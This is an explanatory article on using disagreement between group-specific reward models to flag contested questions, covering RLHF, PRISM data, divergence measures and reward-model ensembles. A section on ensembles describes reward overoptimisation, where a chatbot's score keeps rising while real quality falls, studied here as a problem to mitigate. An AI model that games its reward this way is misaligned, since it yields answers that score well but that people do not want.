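# Disagreement between group reward models as a signal of contested questions

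## Reward models, groups and contested questions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train or steer a chatbot. Most reward models are trained on everyone's choices together, but a group reward model is trained only on the choices of one population, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one party. If several group reward models rank the same two answers differently, the question may be contested, meaning that informed people hold conflicting views on it because their values or interpretations differ. One proposal is to use such disagreement to flag questions that may be contested, so that a chatbot can set out the main positions or leave the decision to someone else.

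### From choices to scores

Reward models come from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

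The second step usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The reward margin m is r(A) − r(B), and the model predicts that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50 per cent, a margin of 1 gives 73 per cent and a margin of 2 gives 88 per cent. For each pair in the training data, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the person chose. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13. Training lowers the average penalty over the dataset, which makes the scores agree more closely with the choices.

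A reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the margin, which is the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own, and raw scores from two separately trained reward models have no common zero. Any measure of between-group divergence (how much the preferences predicted by different group reward models differ for the same pair of answers) therefore has to start from margins or probabilities.

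Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the software returns the one with the highest score. Either way, the score only approximates what people want, and optimising it too hard produces answers that score well but that people don't like, so RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several training stages. Another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. No program can check whether a city should close its streets to cars, so training on such questions still relies on human preferences or written rules.

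### What one score hides

The question of whether a city should expand car-free streets comes from Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research up to October 2026. Suppose that answer A argues for expansion and answer B against, and that two groups of equal size choose between them. In the first group 80 per cent pick A, and in the second 20 per cent do. Half of the pooled choices favour A, so the best-fitting margin is zero.

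The margin is also zero for two thank-you notes that differ by a comma, because nobody cares which one they get and half the people pick each. The pooled score therefore does not distinguish a sharp split from general indifference. Two group reward models could, because they would give margins of about +1.39 and −1.39 on the streets question and would both give zero on the thank-you notes.

Wu and Bodhwani use the same 80 and 20 per cent to show that a model can predict the pooled 50 per cent perfectly while reversing the two groups' figures.

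The split is harder to see when the groups are unequal. If the first group supplies nine-tenths of the choices, the pooled share for A is 74 per cent, which looks like a mild consensus. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that when developers fit one reward model to a mixed population, the best fit is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. The mismatch between the pooled model and a group's own model has a lower bound, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and falls as its share grows. The paper also reports a test on film-review data, in which a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. The language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored length.

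Splitting the data by group leaves the same problem within each group. A margin of 1.39 fits a group in which four in five people firmly want A and the rest firmly want B, but it fits equally well a group whose members all lean mildly towards A. A single group score therefore hides the within-group disagreement in the first case.

### Building a reward model for one group

The most direct method is to train a model on one group's choices alone. Other groups' choices then can't affect the scores, but a small group may supply too few choices to train on. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) reviewed more than 110 works on disagreement among annotators, the people who rate or label training data. They found that the most successful models of annotators use partial pooling, in which people or groups share most of a model's structure but each have some part of their own.

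One practical way to build a group's reward model is to take a model with broad training and continue training it on that group's choices. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a model on mixed data, in which the majority's preferences usually dominate, and then trains it further on a minority's data to produce a specialised model. The specialised model has therefore learned from more than one population, although its last round of training uses only one group's data.

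*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) presents such models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. With the smaller of the two starting models, the shared "global" model correctly predicted an average of 58.6 per cent of held-out choices across the countries. Ordinary fine-tuning on each country's choices raised this average to 62.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy for South Africa from 64.1 to 61.8 per cent. These accuracies are modest, since random guessing would score 50 per cent.

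The more telling test used only the choices that set a country apart from the global model. Ordinary fine-tuning got about 27 per cent of those right. Oh and colleagues then trained only on pairs where the country's annotators had contradicted the global model, which raised the figure to 63 per cent, but accuracy on all choices fell to 47 per cent. When they instead kept every pair and gave less weight to the strongest contradictions, which they regard as possible noise or skew, accuracy on the distinctive choices fell to 18 per cent. The same annotators and starting model can therefore produce country models that are close to the global one or far from it. Divergence between two group reward models depends partly on the people and partly on the training method, so it can be read as a fact about the people only if the method is held fixed.

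A developer can also keep a single model and condition it on group identity by supplying the group's name or profile with the prompt. This requires few resources and works even for groups with hardly any data, because the model uses what it has already learned about them, some of which is stereotype. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave demographic profiles to language models acting as judges and compared their ratings with those of real annotators. For base models, which have not been trained as assistants, adding a profile brought the judgments closer to those of the matching annotators for every group. For instruction-tuned models, adding a Black annotator's profile moved the judgments further from those of Black annotators. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but an Asian profile raised the judges' ratings. These judges were prompted, not trained on each group's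 choices, so the result is stronger evidence against using labels alone than against conditioning in general.

Researchers using any of these methods still have to decide which groups to model. Chakraborty and colleagues use an algorithm to group people by their choices. Grouping people by country or demographic group requires data that record who made each choice.

### The PRISM dataset

Little data of this kind is public, as Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) point out in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Their study and the one by Oh and colleagues both rely on PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in November and December 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). PRISM links the ratings of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to their survey answers about their background, values and wishes for AI.

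After the survey, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number. The instructions called for two conversations on any subject, two on something that reflected the participant's values, and two on something controversial in their community or country.

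Reward models are trained on choices between replies, but PRISM records ratings. Sana and colleagues convert the ratings into choices by pairing replies from the same turn and counting the higher-rated one as chosen, even if the gap is tiny. They do not compare ratings across turns or conversations, because a rating of 70 may not mean the same thing in each.

Survey participants largely agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were more divided on the importance of alignment with values, where ratings formed roughly a bell curve around 54.

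PRISM's British and American samples match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, reports 300 people in each. The other national samples are smaller, and Kirk and colleagues balanced them only by gender, where they could. All participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample as a whole leans White, Western and educated. The models were instructed to keep replies to 50 words or fewer. A "Chilean" reward model built on PRISM therefore reflects the preferences of English-speaking Chileans on one crowdwork site, reacting to short replies from 2023 models.

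Contested questions are also hard to find in PRISM because participants chose their own prompts and the models replied live, so people in two countries seldom rated the same pair of answers. To predict whether Chileans and Israelis would disagree about a given pair, group reward models have to extrapolate from how each country's participants rated answers to other prompts.

### Pluralistic alignment

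Pluralistic alignment, the wider field, is the effort to build AI systems that represent a range of human values rather than a single average. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three aims that later work has kept.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political opinions that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic reply about car-free streets might cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to train a single small model to answer this way.

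Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from one stated perspective. A model told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility should reason about the streets with that priority. Distributional pluralism means matching how often each view occurs in a population. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model's answers over many samples should split in the same proportions.

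Wu and Bodhwani add that none of these aims can be tested until someone specifies whose preferences count: those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. They sorted 29 eligible papers by aim and reference population. Work on steering and on matching distributions covers countries and subgroups well enough, but they found no eligible work on presenting several views that used a country or subgroup as the reference population. The proposal to let differences between groups decide when a chatbot should give several views is very close to this missing work.

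### Four kinds of response

When a chatbot has reason to think a question is contested, one option is to give a balanced answer. On car-free streets, for example, it would set out the main positions fairly without choosing one. This is the everyday form of Overton pluralism and has the same main risk, false balance, in which a weak position gets the same standing as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each position has.

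A clarifying question asks the user for missing information, such as which city they mean or whether they care most about shops, air quality or access. It is useful when people disagree because they read the prompt differently. Xu and Jurgens list ambiguous wording and missing context among the ordinary causes of disagreement between annotators, along with differences in identity and values. Asking will not settle a conflict of values, though it may show which values the user wants to apply.

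A system defers when it passes the decision to the user, a human reviewer or a written rule. It can do so as part of a balanced answer, as when the chatbot describes the options for the streets and leaves the choice to the user, or without describing any options, as when it sends a case to a moderator. A system refuses when it declines the request without passing it to anyone. A user who asks about car-free streets and gets a refusal learns nothing about the dispute, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to refuse.

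### The question and four positions

The question is whether disagreement between group reward models identifies contested questions well enough to justify changing a chatbot's response. No known study tests the whole proposal, from training reward models on separate populations to changing the answer, so the evidence comes from tests of its parts.

Supporters argue that training on pooled data discards real differences between populations, and that group reward models can recover them as a usable signal. Sceptics reply that such disagreement is mostly model error, which also appears in reward-model ensembles, where all the models learn from the same data. Others would settle contested questions through rules that the public helps to write, rather than infer the answers from scores. Critics who draw on social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions,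 argue that any such signal has the same problems as voting.

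## The case for using disagreement between groups

The main argument is that group reward models can distinguish conflict from indifference, as in the example of the car-free streets and the thank-you notes. In a large sample, chance alone rarely makes one group lean towards an answer and another lean away from it. Supporters conclude that a wide gap between accurate group reward models is evidence that the choice matters to people and that they disagree about it. A chatbot could check for such a gap before answering each question.

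### From a question to a response

The process starts with several candidate answers, which must take different positions. Suppose a user asks whether the city should expand its car-free streets. If every candidate favours expansion, the group models can show only which of those answers each group likes best.

Ordinary sampling often produces candidates this similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday chatbot requests. People within each country varied widely in the values they favoured, but the answers from 21 language models did not. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four independently sampled answers contained one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers told a model to write four answers at once, representing diverse values, the figure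 rose to 60 per cent.

A narrow range of candidate replies also limits what a model can learn in training. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard methods of steering language models towards particular values, and all four performed poorly when the data came from PRISM's replies. Country-specific reward models trained on PRISM may therefore have few examples of the contrasts that divide people.

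Candidate answers should also match in length and tone, because two group models can disagree about a long and a short answer to a question that nobody disputes. In MaxMin-RLHF's film-review test, for example, the minority simply wanted shorter text.

Next, every group model scores every candidate, so four candidates and three groups produce twelve scores. These scores are useful only if each model has learned its own group's preferences. A model trained on pooled data can learn a minority's preferences very badly. On DSP, a dataset of differing preference styles, *PAFO* reports that ordinary training on mixed data predicted 79 per cent of majority choices but only 31 per cent of minority choices, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. PAFO's method trains a single model to reproduce the predictions of its group specialists, which raised the minority figure to 74 per cent and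 left the majority figure at 79. This supports the idea that training by group can recover preferences that pooling loses, although giving minority data more weight in a single model also reached 73 per cent.

For each group model, the software then subtracts one candidate's score from another's and applies the logistic function to the difference, which gives the group's predicted probability of preferring the first candidate. Four candidates make six pairs, so developers also have to decide whether one divisive pair is enough to flag a question.

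Finally, the software measures the spread between the groups' probabilities and compares it with a threshold. Developers could set the threshold using questions where surveys already show how the groups divide. The chatbot answers normally unless the spread exceeds the threshold, in which case it gives a balanced answer, asks a clarifying question or defers.

### Three measures of divergence

Suppose there are three groups of equal size and two candidate answers, A and B. One user asks for a bread recipe, and the groups' margins in favour of A are 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2, which give probabilities of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.90. Another user asks about the car-free streets. For that question, the margins are 1.5, −1.2 and 0.3, and the probabilities are 0.82, 0.23 and 0.57.

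The variance of the probabilities is the average squared distance between each group's probability and the mean. It is 0.0003 for the recipe and 0.058 for the streets, so a threshold of 0.02 would flag only the streets. For two equal groups, a variance of 0.02 means their probabilities differ by about 28 percentage points.

Variance depends on the size of every difference, so it is sensitive to how confident the models are. If training made all three models twice as confident, doubling every margin, the variance for the streets would rise from 0.058 to 0.130, although no group had changed its preferred answer. Developers therefore need to check each model's probabilities against real choices before they compare groups.

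A simpler test is whether any two groups prefer opposite answers. Doubling the margins does not change the result. In the recipe example, all three groups prefer A, while in the streets example the second group prefers B. However, the test ignores the strength of the preferences. It counts margins of 0.1 and −0.1 as opposed, even though 52 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other prefer A. It does not count margins of 0.2 and 3.0 as opposed, even though one group is almost evenly split and 95 per cent of the other prefers A.

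Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, combine direction and strength in what they call the Opposition Index:

Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

They designed the index for ratings of how offensive or hateful a text is. Its three terms are the shares of ratings at the bottom, top and middle of the scale. The index is 1 when half the raters choose each extreme, and 0 when either extreme gets no ratings. A developer could adapt it to groups by treating probabilities below 0.3 as low and those above 0.7 as high, which would give 0.44 for the streets and 0 for the recipe. When Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict opposition from the text alone, the models often underestimated it on the items where it was highest. A threshold on predicted opposition could therefore miss some of the sharpest splits.

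An answer's lowest group score comes from the group that likes it least. On the streets question, these scores are probabilities of 0.23 for A and 0.18 for B. With only two candidates, both scores fall below 0.5 exactly when two groups prefer opposite answers, so the lowest score flags the same questions as the simpler test. It becomes more useful when the software must choose a reply from three candidates.

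Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, provide real figures for that choice. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 contested political issues, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The averages across all issues were:

| Answer written from | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
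| A conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| A liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Both, one paragraph each | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

A rule that picks the answer with the highest minimum score would choose the balanced one. Stray and colleagues' own rule is "maximum equal approval", an idea that appeared earlier in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). The rule first discards any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. It then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Without the first step, an answer that both sides disliked equally could win.

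The balanced answer won on 60 per cent of the issues. Results were similar when the researchers replaced the gap with a ratio or with the lowest score, so the choice of formula may matter less than having a broadly acceptable candidate answer. On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10 per cent below its approval of its own side's answer, but on abortion conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower. The researchers divided participants by their stated position on each issue, and a reward model for a country or a party can only approximate that division.

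Variance is better for detecting a split because it reflects the size of the gaps between groups, while the lowest group score is better for choosing a reply.

### Disagreement between and within groups

The variance between groups leaves out disagreement among members of the same group. To see how much it leaves out, let p_g be the share of group g that prefers A, and let p be the share of the whole population. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the variance of individual choices is p(1 − p). *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses this quantity to measure disagreement among annotators. It peaks at 0.25, when the population splits evenly. With groups of equal size, it has two parts:

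p(1 − p) = average of p_g(1 − p_g) + variance of p_g

The proof adds two quantities. The first, the average of p_g(1 − p_g), equals p minus the average of p_g². The second, the variance of p_g, equals the average of p_g² minus p². In the sum, the average of p_g² cancels, leaving p − p². If the groups differ in size, the averages must weight each group by its share of the population, and the result depends on how developers draw the groups.

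On the streets question, p is 0.54 and the total is about 0.248, of which 0.190 lies within groups and 0.058 between them. Doubling the total gives the chance that two people drawn at random from the whole population would choose differently, which is about 50 per cent. For two people from the same group, the chance is double the within-group figure, or about 38 per cent. Group membership explains less than a quarter of the disagreement, even though one group leans strongly towards A and another strongly towards B.

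Now suppose a third user asks whether passengers should recline their seats on a short flight, and every group splits 50:50.

| Question | Probabilities for A | Total | Within groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 0.88, 0.86, 0.90 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.0003 |
| Car-free streets | 0.82, 0.23, 0.57 | 0.248 | 0.190 | 0.058 |
| Reclining seats | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

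The seats question has the highest total disagreement of the three, but its between-group signal is zero, so the chatbot would answer it like any undisputed question. A low signal is therefore not evidence that people agree.

Supporters can still defend using only the between-group part. The total is 0.250 both for the fierce argument about seats and for the choice between two thank-you notes, which nobody cares about. Indifferent groups are all near 0.5, so indifference adds almost nothing to the between-group part. A developer who relies on that part misses conflicts within groups but avoids many false alarms.

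*GRASP* (2023) makes a similar comparison with people's own ratings. It divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. In one dataset, this ratio was slightly above 1 for several groups, so their members agreed with one another a little more than with outsiders. For people aged 30 to 50 from one region, it was 0.60, so they agreed more with outsiders than with one another. A reward model for that group would have little shared preference to learn.

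### Predicting each person's agreement

An early precedent for the proposal used predictions about individuals. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in small groups. Participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model used each group's opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model then estimated how much each person would agree with each statement, given the question and that person's written opinion.

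The researchers trained the reward model on participants' ratings of earlier statements, which they converted into choices between pairs. To rank new statements, they combined the predicted agreement of the n people in a group, u_1 to u_n, with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual benefits into one figure for the group:

W = [(1/n) × Σ u_i^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

The number α sets how much weight the formula gives to the people who agree least. At α = 0 it gives the mean, and as α grows it approaches the lowest individual figure. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the researchers use the geometric mean. Suppose one statement has predicted agreement of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 among three people, and another has 0.65 for each. The first statement has the higher mean, 0.70 to 0.65, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.65 to 0.30.

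Participants preferred the top-ranked statements to those from language models given only instructions or examples more than 70 per cent of the time. They preferred the best of these statements to the best opinion from another member of their group 65 per cent of the time. On questions that had initially divided a group, every member agreed at least somewhat with a statement in 41 per cent of cases. When the researchers secretly left out some people's opinions, those people's agreement with the result was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. The statements therefore reflected particular views and were not just generally pleasing.

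The most relevant comparison is with the same language model without the ranking step, because it isolates the contribution of predicted agreement. Ranking helped, but its estimated effect was less than a third that of fine-tuning the language model. The choice between the mean, the minimum and an intermediate formula made no reliable difference to participants' ratings. Bakker and colleagues point out that ranking by the mean had already improved the ratings of the most dissatisfied members.

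A later system, the Habermas Machine, kept the personalised reward model but used it to predict how each person would rank the statements. The system then combined these rankings using a voting rule, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains. In a study with 5,734 participants, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) found that people preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators.

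Both systems use predicted differences to choose an answer. The proposal for group reward models would also use these differences to decide whether a question is contested, and would have to predict them without collecting new opinions.

### Matching a split without group labels

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement without knowing who the annotators are. They train a small set of reward functions and give each one a fixed weight. Every function votes for whichever of two answers it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes for A is

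p̂(A over B) = Σ_j α_j × 1[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]

Here α_j is the weight of function r_j (unrelated to the α in Bakker and colleagues' formula). The last term is 1 if the function prefers A and 0 if it prefers B. The set is perfectly pairwise calibrated when, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of functions that prefer A equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

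If 63 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, a single function that ranks A higher has an error of 0.37², or about 0.14. Adding a second function that ranks B higher, with a weight of 0.37, removes the error. But the weights stay the same for every pair, so two functions that match one split may fit the next one badly.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one. They train each new function on the error the existing functions leave, then adjust all the weights. They also prove that developers can remove functions that clash with most of the population while limiting the damage to calibration.

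They tested the method on four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair; the annotators were people in three datasets and scoring models in the fourth. Sets of two to four functions had lower error on new prompts than any single function that always picks the majority's choice, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison understates what a single model can do, because it counts only which response the model prefers. An ordinary reward model can express an even split by giving both responses the same score. The experiment therefore shows that a few functions can represent a split, but not that more than one is needed.

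In this method, each function votes entirely for one answer, so the within-function part of the identity is zero and all the disagreement is between functions. A well-calibrated set of functions would detect the 50:50 split that the three group models missed on the seats question. It would also flag the two thank-you notes, since half the annotators choose each. Distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores instead of one, can also represent disagreement without group labels.

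However, a set of reward functions cannot identify who is on each side of a split. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many combinations of individual preferences could produce the same shares, so the functions may not correspond to real groups. They also say that on highly contested issues a neutral answer is often safer than one that mirrors the population. Their method still needs a way to recognise those issues, and the group proposal uses divergence between group reward models to do this.

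### Coverage, cost and who disagrees

Surveys cover only the questions researchers include, whereas a reward model can score answers to any question. Some evidence suggests that predictions about people carry over to new topics. Bakker and colleagues kept whole topics out of training, and participants still preferred the generated statements on those topics to the baselines about as often as on the training topics. Their reward model was given each participant's opinion on the new question, though, so its task was easier than a group model's.

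*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested whether models could predict disagreement without collecting new opinions. The models learned to predict how each of 18 annotators would label social-media posts for hate speech. On new posts, the variance across the predicted labels tracked real disagreement better than two common estimates of a single model's uncertainty. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. A developer who only wants to know that a question is contested may therefore not need a separate model of each group.

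Supporters also claim that group reward models would save money. Bakker and colleagues' study cost about £46,000, and Stray and colleagues needed thousands of participants to evaluate answers to 200 prompts. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business says companies cannot yet afford to run very large surveys regularly, and suggests they could instead survey small groups occasionally and train AI models on the responses. Group reward models would spread the cost of each survey over many questions, although they would still need new data as opinions change.

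Using a separate model for each group also adds to the costs of storage, deployment and inference (the computation for each query), as *PAFO* warns. Sharing most of the network reduces the burden. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took 158 minutes to train a separate model for each annotator, but 22 minutes to train one model with a small output layer for each, compared with 21 minutes for an ordinary single-label model. Another objection in *PAFO* is that developers rarely know which group a user belongs to. The disagreement signal avoids this difficulty because the software runs every group's model on every question.

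The clearest difference between group models and a general disagreement detector is that group models show who disagrees. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system that also does this. A developer allocates jury seats to annotators with particular characteristics. The system then predicts each juror's decision on a new case and displays these predictions alongside the overall verdict.

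On the streets question, a developer would see that the second group's scores favor B and could ask a sample of its members whether they do prefer it. A single disagreement score doesn't show whom to ask. Group scores don't explain the preference, so a developer who wants the group's reasons still has to ask its members.

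## The case for reading disagreement as model error

Group scores show which groups disagree only if each model has learned what its group prefers. Much of the research on reward models starts from the suspicion that the models have not learned this. Each model learns from limited data, and training is partly random, so two models can rank the same answers differently even when the people whose preferences they learned from agree. On this view, disagreement between models is a reason to distrust the scores or collect more data, not to tell users that a question is contested.

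The argument depends on a distinction that Gleave and Irving (2022) apply to reward models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Epistemic uncertainty, or estimation uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and remains however much data a developer collects. Researchers usually classify differences of opinion between annotators as aleatoric.

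Disagreement among models and disagreement among people can each occur without the other. Suppose a developer trains five models on a large pooled dataset in which people split evenly over car-free streets. All five will give a margin close to zero, so the models agree about a question on which people do not. If the data contain almost nothing about repairing clocks, the five models may give very different margins for two answers about clock repair, although every clockmaker would choose the same one.

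*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) builds the sceptical view into its mathematics by assuming that each answer has one true reward and that people differ in how reliably they choose the better answer. The model multiplies the difference in reward between two answers by a number that depends on the person's circumstances. People with a positive multiplier tend to choose the answer with the higher reward, and the paper calls the behaviour of everyone else "non-expert or even adversarial". Two groups that split 80 to 20 and 20 to 80 over car-free streets fit this model exactly, with multipliers of 1 and −1. But the model then treats one group as wrong because it assumes a single true reward, not because of anything in the data.

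### Ensembles and their rules

The models in a reward-model ensemble learn from the same data, so researchers vary the training to make them differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on identical data with different random seeds. The seed determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer, which produces the score. Gleave and Irving also resampled the data. For each model, they counted each comparison twice with 50 per cent probability and otherwise left it out.

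Coste and colleagues tested three rules for combining the scores. If R_1(a) to R_k(a) are the scores that k models give to answer a, the rules are:

Mean: M(a) = (1/k) × Σ R_i(a)

Worst case: W(a) = the lowest of R_1(a), …, R_k(a)

Uncertainty-weighted: U(a) = M(a) − λ × (1/k) × Σ (R_i(a) − M(a))²

The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a multiple, λ, of the variance, so it marks down answers on which the models disagree. Here is an example with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in the researchers' best-of-N tests:

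| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 0.5, 1.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 |

The mean favours B. The two cautious rules favour A, because B's high average may come from models that have overrated it.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a large reward model in place of people. They used it to label the training data for the smaller models and later to judge whether the chatbot's answers had really improved. They also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped, to imitate how often human annotators disagree. When the software chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. With flipped labels, the mean did not prevent it, and ensembles improved the final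 result by up to about 75 per cent over the average single model.

This is good evidence for caution when there is one right standard. But the experiment has no groups with different values, and every flipped label is a mistake by design, so the result cannot show that disagreement between real people is a mistake.

Applying the worst-case rule is the same calculation as taking the lowest group score, so a low result could come from a bad estimate or an unhappy group.

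### Whether spread tracks error

If spread were a good measure of error, models would disagree most where they are most wrong. Gleave and Irving tested this with summaries of online posts. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained the ensemble on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they knew how far each prediction was from the truth. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with 3 models and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 models, spread explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

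Spread also did not help in choosing which comparisons annotators should label. Models trained on 4,096 comparisons that Gleave and Irving chose by spread were no more accurate than models trained on 4,096 random ones.

Reward models may be too alike when they all start from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) strongly support this idea in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on familiar data. But when each picked the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining overrated one another's choices.

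Because ensemble spread misses much of the error in these results, sceptics can't treat it as a full measure of error, and supporters can't treat a small spread as proof that a difference between groups is real.

### Ten models, one dataset

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much reward models disagree when nothing about the people differs. They trained ten models under identical conditions on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. The models then scored answers from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt has an accepted and a rejected answer. The scores lay on a scale from 1 to 20. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the variance of the ten scores for the accepted answer, and the variance of the ten margins between the accepted and rejected answers. The medians were:

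| Type of prompt | Variance of scores | Variance of margins |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Harder chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large for models trained on the same choices. Much of this variance comes from offsets, where one model scores both answers higher than another does. Offsets cancel in the margin, the difference between the two answers' scores, which is what the group proposal uses. On reasoning prompts, the ten models' margins are almost identical.

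On chat prompts, the remaining noise is large enough to look like a dispute. In the streets example, the three groups' margins were 1.5, −1.2 and 0.3, with a sample variance of 1.83. For ten models of the same population, the variance on chat prompts has a median of 1.38 and a mean of 2.37. A developer with only one model per group could therefore see margins as far apart as those in the streets example even if the groups had identical preferences.

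The "ten models" were ten final layers trained on one shared, frozen network. Fully separate models might disagree more. But nine of the layers were new and trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may be left over from their starting weights. The experiment shows that noise can be as large as a plausible group difference, but the exact figures may not carry over to other reward models.

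*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) takes variance from two sources. One is the spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models, and the other is a language model instructed to represent a diverse population and give a wider range of scores where people would disagree strongly. Both variances enter the training formula in the same place and discourage the chatbot from giving high-variance answers. An answer that divides people is therefore treated the same way as one that the models have scored unreliably.

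### Measuring the uncertainty better

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four common ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. The first two are ensembles. One puts several small scoring networks on a frozen language model, and the other trains several sets of adapters, which are small additions to the weights throughout the model. The third method switches off random parts of a single model each time it scores an answer. The fourth is Bayesian and calculates how far the weights of a single scoring layer could vary given the data.

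Each method produces an interval around every score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers do not overlap. The paper's main ranking rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. No method ranked first throughout. The size and starting point of the language model affected the results most. Methods that froze the language model did much better if it had already been tuned as a reward model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

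*RewardUQ* also warns that researchers often overlook offsets, which can make the spread look larger than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues had already noted that offsets make the minimum and median of several models' scores meaningless. They add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Group models need the same precaution if a developer plans to use the lowest group score.

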